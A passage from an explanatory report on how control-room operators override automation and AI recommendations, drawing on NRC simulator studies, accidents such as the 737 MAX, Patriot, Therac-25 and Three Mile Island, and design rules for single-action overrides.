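The NRC researchers had mainly worried about distraction and were more surprised by the data-limited effect, which appeared in both simulator studies. In the first, six two-person crews of professional operators each handled 16 simulated events. When the alarm list grew longer than one screen, older alarms moved to further pages. Some operators stopped scrolling once they became busy, and most gave up on the lists and relied on alarm tiles, which are labelled lights in fixed positions. Operators also did not want to close a trend graph to make room for another page of alarms.

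The second study followed five crews after computer-based alarms, procedures and displays were installed in a conventional control room. The crews chose a set of trend graphs at the start of each session and rarely changed it. Operators said they could not spare the time to set up a graph in an emergency and wanted ready-made displays that opened with one click.

Real events followed the same pattern. At one of the chemical plants, an operator apparently took a series of alarms for nuisance alarms, so he did not open the displays that would have shown their causes. He missed the early stages of a serious cascading failure, which an operator on the next shift discovered. In 1984, high-temperature alarms for two fuel channels at an advanced gas-cooled reactor apparently scrolled off the screen before anyone noticed them. A computer scan picked up the problem half an hour later, and the operators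 shut the reactor down by hand.

Like the event reports from Chinese nuclear plants, these cases show that the problem is real but not how often it causes harm.

Lack of time only partly explains why operators avoided navigation, since they also avoided it when they were not busy. Some did not know where to find the information or how to set up a display, and many said they had received poor training or none in using the screens. Others did not expect the information to be worth the effort. Some operators at the chemical plants waited for alarms instead of searching the displays for early signs of trouble. Plant staff called this "operating by exception", and managers discouraged it.

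### Fixed screens and single buttons

The keyhole effect, which leaves most of a plant's displays out of sight at any moment, explains much of this behaviour. Operators tend to pick a few displays and leave them in place, which turns a flexible system into something like an old wall panel. Designers expect them instead to compensate for the keyhole effect by calling up whatever displays the situation requires.

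Operators have good reasons to avoid changing their displays. They can scan a fixed layout as easily as the old panels, whereas a display that keeps changing needs conscious attention. A new page may also cover one that the operator is still using. At one chemical plant, operators who had to change displays during an interruption sometimes couldn't remember which task they had left unfinished. Anaesthesiologists in another study likewise arranged a flexible patient monitor so that they rarely had to change it.

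Operators at the first nuclear plant seldom changed displays. In *Site Visit #1*, an appendix to the report, they estimated that they made 20 to 25 changes in an 11-hour shift, or about one every half hour, and 50 to 60 on a busy shift. Crews in the simulated Korean control room switched screens far more readily, but they were dealing with emergencies and worked almost entirely through soft controls.

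At the same plant, each section of the main panel had a keyboard with buttons that opened the displays for that section. Operators could also open these displays from any other screen through a menu, but this took an extra step and up to six more seconds, and they had to use a light pen that sometimes misfired. They generally preferred to walk to the right button. When one operator demonstrated a small reduction in reactor power, he made repeated trips between panels, although he could have opened most of the displays on a single screen. Walking to each panel also let him see the related switches and gauges.

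At one of the chemical plants, operators could open a display by pressing one dedicated button or by typing a three-digit code and "Enter", which took four key presses. They preferred the button, but this may not have been because it took fewer presses, since they also had to remember the codes. Operators sometimes had trouble remembering which of the 25 to 35 buttons they needed, too. A console with a separate "reject" button for every possible recommendation would probably cause the same trouble.

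With more screens, operators have less need to choose which displays to keep open. The console with the most screens in the chemical complex had eight, and a senior operator there wanted 14 so that he could keep the key displays open and use the remaining screens for everything else. This may be one reason why the Finnish operators who got more screens than originally planned did not consider navigation a major problem. The 2002 findings describe older equipment and may not apply to every digital control room.

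### A safety review with a low threshold

To judge whether skipping screens might make a plant less safe, the NRC researchers asked four experts to assess an imaginary plant that replaced its conventional panels with computer displays, on-screen procedures and soft controls. The experts specialised in interface design, plant operations, risk assessment and safety analysis.

Four people answered seven questions about the change, such as whether it might make a known type of accident more probable or its consequences worse. Each answered alone before the four agreed on joint answers. A single answer of "likely" was enough to classify the whole change as "likely to be potentially safety significant".

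The change easily met this standard. The experts thought it likely that the new interface could increase both the probability and the consequences of known accidents and equipment failures. For example, operators might not keep up with changing alarms, or might not reach a control quickly.

The published results are inconsistent on two answers. According to the report's first volume, the change could create a new type of accident, but in the second volume the answer is "not likely". The experts also answered that the change was likely to reduce the margin of safety, but according to the explanation printed below that answer, a reduction is unlikely. The overall result would be the same without these two answers.

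The review is still weak evidence because it consists of four people's judgements about a plant that did not exist. The NRC concludes only that regulators should examine such interfaces, and does not call them unsafe.

### From unopened pages to refusals never attempted

The NRC researchers studied displays, alarms and ordinary controls, so applying their findings to AI recommendations is an inference. If busy operators do not open a second page of alarms, they may not open an advice panel to reject a recommendation either.

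At pump B, skipping screens could keep an operator from refusing the recommendation in two ways. An operator who doesn't open the vibration trend may never doubt the recommendation. Another may have a vague doubt but decide it doesn't justify opening the panel, finding the item and typing a reason. A "reject" button on the banner would help only the second operator, because the first needs to see the evidence without having to look for it.

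An operator who rejects a recommendation knows exactly what the clicks will achieve, unlike one who opens a page that may contain nothing useful. Operators do go through several screens when they want to act. At the second nuclear plant, using a soft control meant opening a display, selecting a variable, opening another display, entering a value and confirming it, and then perhaps checking the result on a third display. This is about as long as the rejection procedure for pump B. An operator who is certain that stopping the pump would be a mistake will probably complete either one.

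The inference is therefore strongest for operators who are busy and have only mild doubts. Their inaction matters most under management by exception, though under management by consent they may click "accept" just to clear the banner.

The earlier figures for the tank example, 65% of overrides in time with the screens and 86% with the button, assumed that everyone who noticed the problem tried to override. If a third of them never started the longer procedure, only 43% would override in time. Discouragement would then prevent about as many timely overrides as delay does. The one-third figure is illustrative, since the NRC researchers did not measure how often operators give up on an action.

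Extra time solves the problem of delay, but it may not help operators who are discouraged from trying. Those who never tried to stop the tank from filling would let it overflow even if they had 600 seconds, although some might come back to the problem once they were less busy.

### What pilots say about overriding

In the survey of 206 airline pilots, most preferred consent but moved towards exception under time pressure. Of the pilots, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point, and substantial numbers found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both.

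The last answer sounds contradictory, but the pilots may have been thinking of different functions. Control rooms have the same two problems. At one industrial plant mentioned in the NRC's interviews, operators could open or close an electrical breaker just by pointing at its icon. They knew which icons worked this way but still occasionally operated equipment by accident.

Surveys like this can show what pilots want and remember, and they help predict which designs pilots will resent or try to get around. But they can't show how quickly a pilot would veto a bad action, or whether the pilot would notice it. The 78.2% is also a share of pilots, not of flights, so a pilot whom the automation surprised once in 20 years counts as much as one whom it surprises every month.

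Pilots' preference for management by exception under time pressure is similarly hard to interpret. They may have judged that the automation makes better decisions than they do when time is short, or they may have wanted fewer requests for approval while busy, much as control-room operators wanted fewer screens to open. Only the first reason suggests that they would be comfortable with the automation acting on a recommendation they had not checked.

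### How control rooms use AI in late 2026

Much of the AI now in use at nuclear plants handles paperwork. In 2024, Atomic Canyon, an American software company, installed a system at the Diablo Canyon plant in California that searches the plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, early users of the company's newer assistant include Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. Atomic Canyon claims the new product moves nuclear AI into "everyday operational use". But when an operator receives the wrong document, there is no recommended plant action to override.

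The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) quotes one researcher who expected AI to reduce the cost of documentation and another who said it should help people make decisions rather than replace them.

A tool from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory is closer to the operator's work. It diagnoses faults from plant data and physical models, and a language model explains the diagnosis in plain words. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes the tool as a possible change to the work, not a routine part of it. A clear explanation might help an operator at pump B see that the AI did not know about the technician, but it might also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

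Regulators are still working out what to require. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports on a mock case that participants worked through in an international project on AI for real-time monitoring of nuclear plants. They suggested that fixed rules or physical models should check the AI's output for high-stakes decisions. Such a check could catch advice that contradicts the physics of the plant but, like the safeguard in the formaldehyde experiment, could not catch an error caused by a missing fact. In September 2026 the NRC held its seventh workshop on AI, with regulatory and technical questions still on the agenda.

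Electricity grids appear to have gone beyond using AI for advice. RAND, a research organisation that does not sell these systems, reports in *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* that grid operators have begun to use AI to monitor transmission lines and to isolate faults, which involves disconnecting part of the network. Where software does this without waiting for approval, people can only reverse it. RAND also says that AI is helping to create a grid that runs second by second, much faster than human operators can respond. An override button would be of little use at that speed, as in the tank example with only 10 seconds available.

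RAND researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a power grid in which some grid operators had AI and others did not. As the number with AI increased, the performance of the whole grid began to decline, because those without it struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. An operator may therefore have to respond to the results of a recommendation that somebody else accepted, a problem that no override button would solve.

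Many other grid projects are still at the research or planning stage. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, several of them on grid operations (POWER Magazine, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). One of the scientists involved says that operators today analyse only a few of the billions of possible situations. He claims that his models can speed up studies of new data-centre connections by up to a thousand times. Those studies now take months or years, so nobody has to decide within half a minute whether to reject their results.

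Vendors' descriptions can make some uses of AI sound closer to control-room work than they are. Air Space Intelligence (2026), a software company, announced that it would bring "operational AI" to the utility National Grid. The AI's first tasks are to help decide where to connect new energy sources, plan for extreme weather and map outages. Only outage mapping is likely to concern an operator on shift.

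A trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is more relevant to overrides. The laboratory and Amazon's cloud-computing business plan to test AI tools in the laboratory's own grid control centre. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* gives examples of decisions the tools could support, such as where to shut off power during a wildfire. One of the laboratory's researchers says they want to help operators "without overwhelming" them with information. This is one partner's stated aim, and the trial has yet to test whether the tools achieve it.

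Trials like this could also record how often operators reject recommendations, but the rejection rate alone would be easy to misread. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and operators reject 20. The rejection rate is 2%, but the operators could have caught anywhere from none of the errors to 40% of them, depending on how many of the rejected recommendations were wrong.

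Engineers would therefore have to judge afterwards which recommendations were wrong, preferably without knowing how the operators had responded. A control room that shortened its rejection procedure could then compare the share of wrong recommendations that operators rejected before and after the change. The quality of the advice or other conditions might also have changed, so the comparison would be less conclusive than an experiment. But it would involve experienced operators doing their normal work, with real consequences if they failed to reject a wrong recommendation.

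## Accidents in which reversal came too late or was too easy

Accidents involve surprise and real consequences, which simulators lack. The four cases here concern an airliner, a missile system, a radiotherapy machine and a nuclear reactor. The automation in all four followed rules that engineers had written, rather than using modern AI to make recommendations, but people still had to decide whether to let it continue.

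| Accident | What the automation did | How people could override it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading | Trim switches for a few seconds, cutout switches for good |
| Patriot missile batteries, 2003 | Classified friendly aircraft as missiles | Withhold or halt the launch |
| Therac-25, 1985 to 1987 | Paused treatment after a fault | Press one key to continue |
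| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Started emergency cooling | Stop the pumps or reduce their flow |

The automation was wrong on the 737 MAX and at the Patriot batteries, and people did not stop it in time. People overrode the Therac-25's pauses and the reactor's emergency cooling, which were responses to real faults.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail (an adjustment pilots call trim). The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House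 Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two ways pilots could stop MCAS. Switches on the control wheel moved the stabiliser back at once, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it from reactivating, the crew had to hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle if they were on, flip two cutout switches and then trim by hand.

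On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude displays disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed back each time but did not fully undo the last few pushes. All 189 people on board died.

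A different crew had dealt with the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several pushes, the captain flipped the cutout switches. When he switched the trim back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the trim out again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The lasting override therefore worked for a crew that recognised that they needed it.

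Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This disconnected the pilots' own electric trim along with MCAS. The nose was still trimmed too low, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that electric trim had been reconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

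A simpler cutout would probably not have been enough for the Ethiopian crew, who had stopped the automation but still had to undo what it had done. If they had used the cutout after the first push, they would have had less to undo. Similarly, a button that blocks further commands would not restart the fictional pump B once it had stopped.

### A pilot who reacts in four seconds

When Boeing assessed the safety of MCAS, it assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down push as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for, and respond within four seconds. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, permitted such assumptions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that an international review panel later found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times.

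In November 2012, a Boeing engineer wrote to colleagues about simulator tests of this fault during a tightening turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft had picked up too much speed. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee's staff found no sign that anyone had passed it on to the FAA.

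Ten seconds was not the deadline in the two crashes, however. The test covered one particular manoeuvre, Boeing later gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser, and the accident crews stayed in the air for minutes by trimming back. The test is important because it showed that the assumed response time did not fit every pilot, though two pilots are too few to show how common this is.

The calculation from the tank example gives a rough idea. If the median pilot takes four seconds and response times are spread as widely as in that example, the share who take longer than ten seconds is

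1 − Φ( ln(10 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.6 ) = 6%

That is about one pilot in 16. The spread of response times is a guess, but a design that is safe only when pilots respond in a typical time will fail for some of them under almost any spread.

Boeing's later simulator tests also made the fault easier to recognise. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would have caused the movement. The test pilots therefore did not have to cope with the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Such alerts mostly slow pilots' understanding and decisions, so they can delay an override even when the switches are within reach.

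Boeing had also judged repeated pushes to be no worse than a single one. After the Lion Air crash, investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two pushes if nobody corrected the trim.

The timelines above come from the preliminary accident reports, and the NTSB stressed when it published its recommendations that it had not analysed the pilots' actions. The evidence is therefore stronger on Boeing's assumptions than on why each crew responded as it did. Response times remained an issue for the industry and were one of the twelve topics in GAMA (2023), a review by an association of aircraft manufacturers.

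### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats but a crew member has to order the launch, which is called management by consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone halts it, which is called management by exception. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*).

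On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. Britain's Ministry of Defence said they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. In a second incident, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

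Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the launch. That person could have refused by doing nothing, and no override can take less effort, so the problem was the person's judgement rather than the control.

The British inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known this, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. Dekker and Woods had found the same dilemma among air traffic controllers, but here the crew's own lives were at stake. The crew had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

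Other failures left the battery's crew with little evidence that the software's classification was wrong. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was working on its own because parts of its communications system were still on their way to the region. The Ministry of Defence also blamed the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which were too loose for the threat from Iraq. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

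Training and staffing made matters worse. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an assessment for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that tests had shown the software misclassifying targets, but training never covered this. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

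Patriot's record also shows that software can rarely be wrong and still be dangerous to trust. According to Hawley, American units fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, puts the number of coalition flights at 41,000. The batteries therefore fired at only about one in 20,000 friendly flights, but 18% of the targets they fired at were friendly because missiles were so much rarer than friendly flights.

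The same can happen with AI recommendations about rare faults. If the software at the fictional plant wrongly flagged a healthy pump as failing once in 1,000 days, and a bearing really failed once in 4,000 days, four out of five recommendations to stop a pump would be wrong. An operator who knew only that the software was right on 999 days out of 1,000 would trust those recommendations far too much.

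The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. But human judgement failed in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship had a similar system, Aegis, but the Navy left more of the decisions to people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a climbing airliner, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

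Ding (2024) argues that earlier decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how to develop the software were central to both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot accidents, though he does not deny that people also made mistakes. The Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

### Therac-25 and the key that resumed treatment

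The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. The standard account is Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could stop itself in two ways when something went wrong. A "treatment suspend" required the operator to reset the whole machine, but after a "treatment pause" the operator only had to press "P", for "proceed", to continue treatment with the same settings. The software allowed up to five pauses before it required a reset.

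Pressing "P" was a single-action override of an automatic stop. Finding out why the machine had stopped took much more work, because the screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. Operators saw such messages often, and most had nothing to do with patient safety. Pressing "P" was the quickest way back to the job, just as accepting was the quickest way for website visitors to dismiss a consent request.

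At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine paused after about five seconds and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed "P" after each pause until the fifth, when the software suspended treatment. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt something like an electric shock during radiation therapy on a Therac-25. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that suggested too small a dose. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again as he was trying to get up. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

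The first overdose in Tyler took less than a second, so no human override could have prevented it. The machine might have prevented the second overdose if it had made the operator find out what was wrong before continuing. The deeper causes were software errors and the designers' decision to rely on software alone for protection that an earlier model had also provided in hardware.

### Three Mile Island and the cooling that operators cut back

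On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode an automatic safety system that was working correctly. The main official account is the October 1979 report of a presidential commission led by John Kemeny.

| Time from the start | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop |
| 3 seconds | A relief valve opens to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit |
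| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close, but it sticks open and coolant escapes |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one pump and throttle the flow from the other |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |

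The operators concluded that the cooling circuit held too much water because a gauge showed the level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure. They had been trained never to let this tank fill completely. The circuit was actually losing water through the stuck valve. A light on the panel had gone out when the control system signalled the valve to close, but it did not show whether the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

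The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages. Instead, about half of the reactor's core melted.

The operators had well over an hour to turn the pumps back up before the water level fell below the top of the core, but they still believed there was too much water.

Three Mile Island is the main case against making every override easy. Automatic protection is usually right when it starts, so easier overrides give operators far more chances to cancel a correct action than to stop a wrong one. Suppose a better override control leads operators to override 80% of wrong actions instead of 50%, but also 2% of correct actions instead of 1%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 automatic actions.

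| Kind of automation | Wrong actions | Extra justified overrides | Extra mistaken overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency protection, wrong 1% of the time | 10 | 3 | About 10 |
| AI recommendations, wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 30 | 9 |

The rates are invented, but many others would give the same result. The more reliable the automation is, the more correct actions operators will cancel with an easy override for each error they catch. The harm from each mistake also matters. Injecting unneeded water into a reactor can be a nuisance and may damage equipment, but cutting off needed water can destroy the core.

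This argument does not justify five screens for rejecting the advice about pump B. The software there advises on protecting a machine and is no substitute for emergency cooling. If the vessel overheated and a separate safety system began to flood it with cold water, an operator should have to meet a stricter test to stop that system.

After the accident, the NRC told operators of similar reactors to leave the emergency pumps running, generally for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. The rule limited when operators could override the pumps, without making the controls slower to use once an override was justified.

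### Shutdowns that nobody intended

The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling deliberately, but people can also trigger a single-action control by accident, as the participant at the simulated formaldehyde plant did by clicking "emergency shutdown."

Published accounts of emergency power-off buttons are mostly anecdotes. The best known is in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. A programmer's small daughter, Molly, pressed the big red switch on an IBM mainframe twice in one day, and staff improvised a plastic cover for it. Programmers still call such a cover a "molly-guard".

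Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes a worker at the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia whose shirt caught on the handle of a circuit breaker while he was cleaning a floor. He tripped the breaker as he pulled himself free, and the reactor shut down for four days, at a cost of several hundred thousand dollars.

Neither accident hurt anyone, because a computer or reactor that is off is usually safe. Cutting the power to a grid control room or a hospital could do much more harm. For pump B, a stray click on "reject" does harm only if the bearing is really failing.

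More screens don't reliably prevent unwanted actions either. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent out a false warning of a ballistic missile. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, the employee who sent it said he had mistaken a drill for a real attack, though Kahn and colleagues attribute the alert to a menu whose options were hard to tell apart. The employee clicked "yes" at a confirmation prompt, which does little to stop someone who is mistaken but sure. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared a message for withdrawing a false alert.

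Guards, such as covers over buttons, have the same limitation. A cover would have stopped Molly, but the operators at Three Mile Island would have lifted it.

### What accident reports can prove

A single accident report can establish that something is possible. The Lion Air recordings show that a crew can keep reversing an automatic action for minutes without permanently stopping it, and Three Mile Island shows that trained operators can cancel a correct safety action.

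Like the event reports from Chinese nuclear plants, accident reports can't show how often overrides fail, because successful overrides rarely lead to an investigation. Three late overrides at a plant in ten years would be a failure rate of 10% if operators had attempted 30 overrides, and 0.1% if they had attempted 3,000. Investigators looked closely at the Lion Air captain's successful use of the cutout switches largely because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. These four cases are also famous disasters rather than a representative sample, so they can't show whether overrides are more often too hard or too easy.

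An accident report also can't prove that a different interface would have prevented the harm. The Tornado might have survived if its identification equipment had worked, if the battery had been in contact with other units, if the software's criteria had been tighter or if the crew had waited. Each of these factors may have been necessary for the accident, so investigators can't divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. Hindsight makes the judgement harder, because investigators already know which of the many alarms and readings mattered.

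Reports of near misses help with some of these problems, because others can learn of a danger, and how people recovered from it, before anyone is hurt. In September 1977 a relief valve also stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling for much the same reason. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, before the core was damaged. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake 18 months later, because nobody had passed on a clear warning.

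## How a single-action override is designed

No single standard sets out how an operator should reject an AI recommendation in a control room. The closest rules deal with emergency stops, autopilots, on-screen controls and AI in general, so a designer has to combine them.

### Rules for stops, autopilots, screens and AI

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. It applies to machines that could injure someone or damage equipment, and does not cover rejecting an AI recommendation.

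The US rule for airliner autopilots, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires that each pilot be able to disconnect the automation quickly. The FAA's *Flight guidance system* (2022) puts the autopilot's disconnect control on both control wheels, where it must be "readily accessible" to pilots as they fly.

O'Hara and Fleger give detailed review criteria for nuclear control rooms, though reviewers may accept a design that departs from these criteria. The criteria for soft controls come largely from the NRC's 2000 study *Soft Controls*, which drew on incident reports, interviews and plant visits but found relatively few experiments on soft controls in process plants. Some of the criteria are therefore based on research into simpler tasks, such as word processing, or on accepted practice.

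The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts written for AI. Its *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no limit on the number of steps or the time these actions take. But it requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which would be hard to claim if rejecting a recommendation took 22 seconds of a 30-second veto window.

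These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The critical infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in, for example, electricity supply or road traffic. A system that only gives maintenance advice at a chemical plant, like the one at pump B, may fall outside it.

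### Always visible, in one place

An operator should not have to look for the override. O'Hara and Fleger describe soft controls as "available but not necessarily present", because an operator may have to call them up first. The autopilot rule avoids this by requiring the button to be where the pilot's hand already is. In a control room, the equivalent is a physical button on the desk or a strip of the screen that no other window can cover.

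Separate buttons for every recommendation would be hard to tell apart, so the practical solution is one button in a fixed place that applies to the current recommendation. But if a recommendation about pump A replaces one about pump B just as the operator clicks, the operator rejects the wrong recommendation.

This is a form of mode error, in which the same action has a different effect from the one the user expects. Three measures reduce the risk:

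- The button carries the name of the equipment.
- New recommendations queue up behind the current one instead of replacing it.
- The button does not respond for the first half second after its content changes.

Under management by exception, the countdown for a queued recommendation could run out before the operator has seen it. The software should therefore start each countdown only when the recommendation appears on the screen. If the plant cannot wait that long, automatic protection should handle the action.

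Giving the override a fixed place on several workstations also lets two operators respond at once. O'Hara and Fleger want each operator to know what the others are doing with a shared control, so that nobody unknowingly reverses a colleague's action. The designer has to decide what happens if one operator accepts a recommendation while another rejects it. At pump B, the rejection should prevail, because the pump then keeps running while they talk.

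### One action, one defined result

An operator in a hurry should not have to work out which combination of commands will make the plant safe. The designer can do this in advance and attach the whole sequence to a single control.

This is easy for a rejection, because the plant stays as it is, but harder for a reversal. In the tank example, a stop button that only halted the software would leave the inlet valve open, and the tank would overflow. The button has to close the valve and block further commands from the software. The "safe state" in Article 14 should therefore be a safe state of the plant, even though the article's wording is about the AI system.

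Some processes have no single safe state. Disconnecting a power line can protect that line but overload its neighbours, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. One action can still take control away from the AI, but people or other automation have to keep running the process. The designer's definition of "off" then determines what the operator gets back.

### What "off" should mean

"Off" can mean at least three things. The equipment can hold its last setting, return to the setting it had before the AI changed it, or follow a manual control.

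Suppose an AI system controls the cooling-water valve on the vessel at the fictional plant. The reaction gives off 700 kilowatts of heat, and each percentage point of valve opening removes 10 kilowatts, so the temperature is steady with the valve 70% open. Early this morning, when the reaction was slower, the operator set the valve to 40% by hand and then turned on the AI. Now the operator wants to turn the AI off.

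| Meaning of "off" | Valve | What happens to the vessel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the last setting | 70% | The temperature stays steady |
| Return to the previous setting | 40% | The vessel heats up |
| Manual control, with the dial still at 40% | 40% | The vessel heats up |
| Manual control, starting from the AI's setting | 70% | The temperature stays steady until the operator changes the valve |

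At 40%, the water removes only 400 kilowatts, so 300 kilowatts stay in the vessel. If its contents absorb as much heat as five tonnes of water, they need about 21,000 kilojoules to warm by one degree. The temperature therefore rises by

300 ÷ 21,000 = 0.014°C per second, or about 0.86°C per minute.

If the safe limit is 5°C above the current temperature, the vessel reaches it in just under six minutes. The plant was running well, and the override caused the upset.

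Engineers use bumpless transfer to prevent a sudden jump when a person takes over from automatic control. The manual control continuously copies the automatic setting, so both match at the moment of takeover. Similarly, the aviation rule 14 CFR 25.1329 requires that disconnecting the autopilot in normal conditions disturb the flight path only slightly.

Holding the last setting can also be wrong. Suppose a faulty temperature sensor has led the AI to close the valve from 70% to 40%. Holding the valve at 40% would keep the mistake, whereas returning it to 70% would fix it. In the tank example, holding the last setting would leave the inlet valve open. The designer therefore has to choose what the override does for each piece of equipment and should label the button accordingly, for example "AI off, hold valve at 70%".

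If the valve has to move, the control system can move it gradually. O'Hara and Fleger recommend limiting the speed of a change where this gives people time to correct a wrong command without making the plant less safe. If the valve closed from 70% to 40% at three percentage points a minute, the vessel would take almost 11 minutes to reach the limit instead of six. A gradual change would be a mistake in the tank example, where the valve has to close at once.

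The AI may also have been masking a fault. O'Hara and Fleger give the example of a leaking tank, where automation keeps the level normal by pumping in more water. The operators may not know of the leak until the pump can no longer keep up. An operator who turned the automation off and set the usual inflow would see the level drop for no obvious reason. A display that compares the current inflow with its normal value would reveal the leak before the handover.

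Manual control also works only if someone is ready to take over. An operator who turns off an AI system because it has become a distraction may be too busy to adjust a valve by hand. An older automatic controller that keeps the temperature at a fixed value may then be a better fallback than a person.

### Refusing takes no more effort than accepting

If refusing a recommendation takes extra steps, operators may accept it despite their doubts, but none of the rules above explicitly requires accepting and refusing to take equal effort. The closest is O'Hara and colleagues' principle that directing and reconfiguring automation should add as little work as possible.

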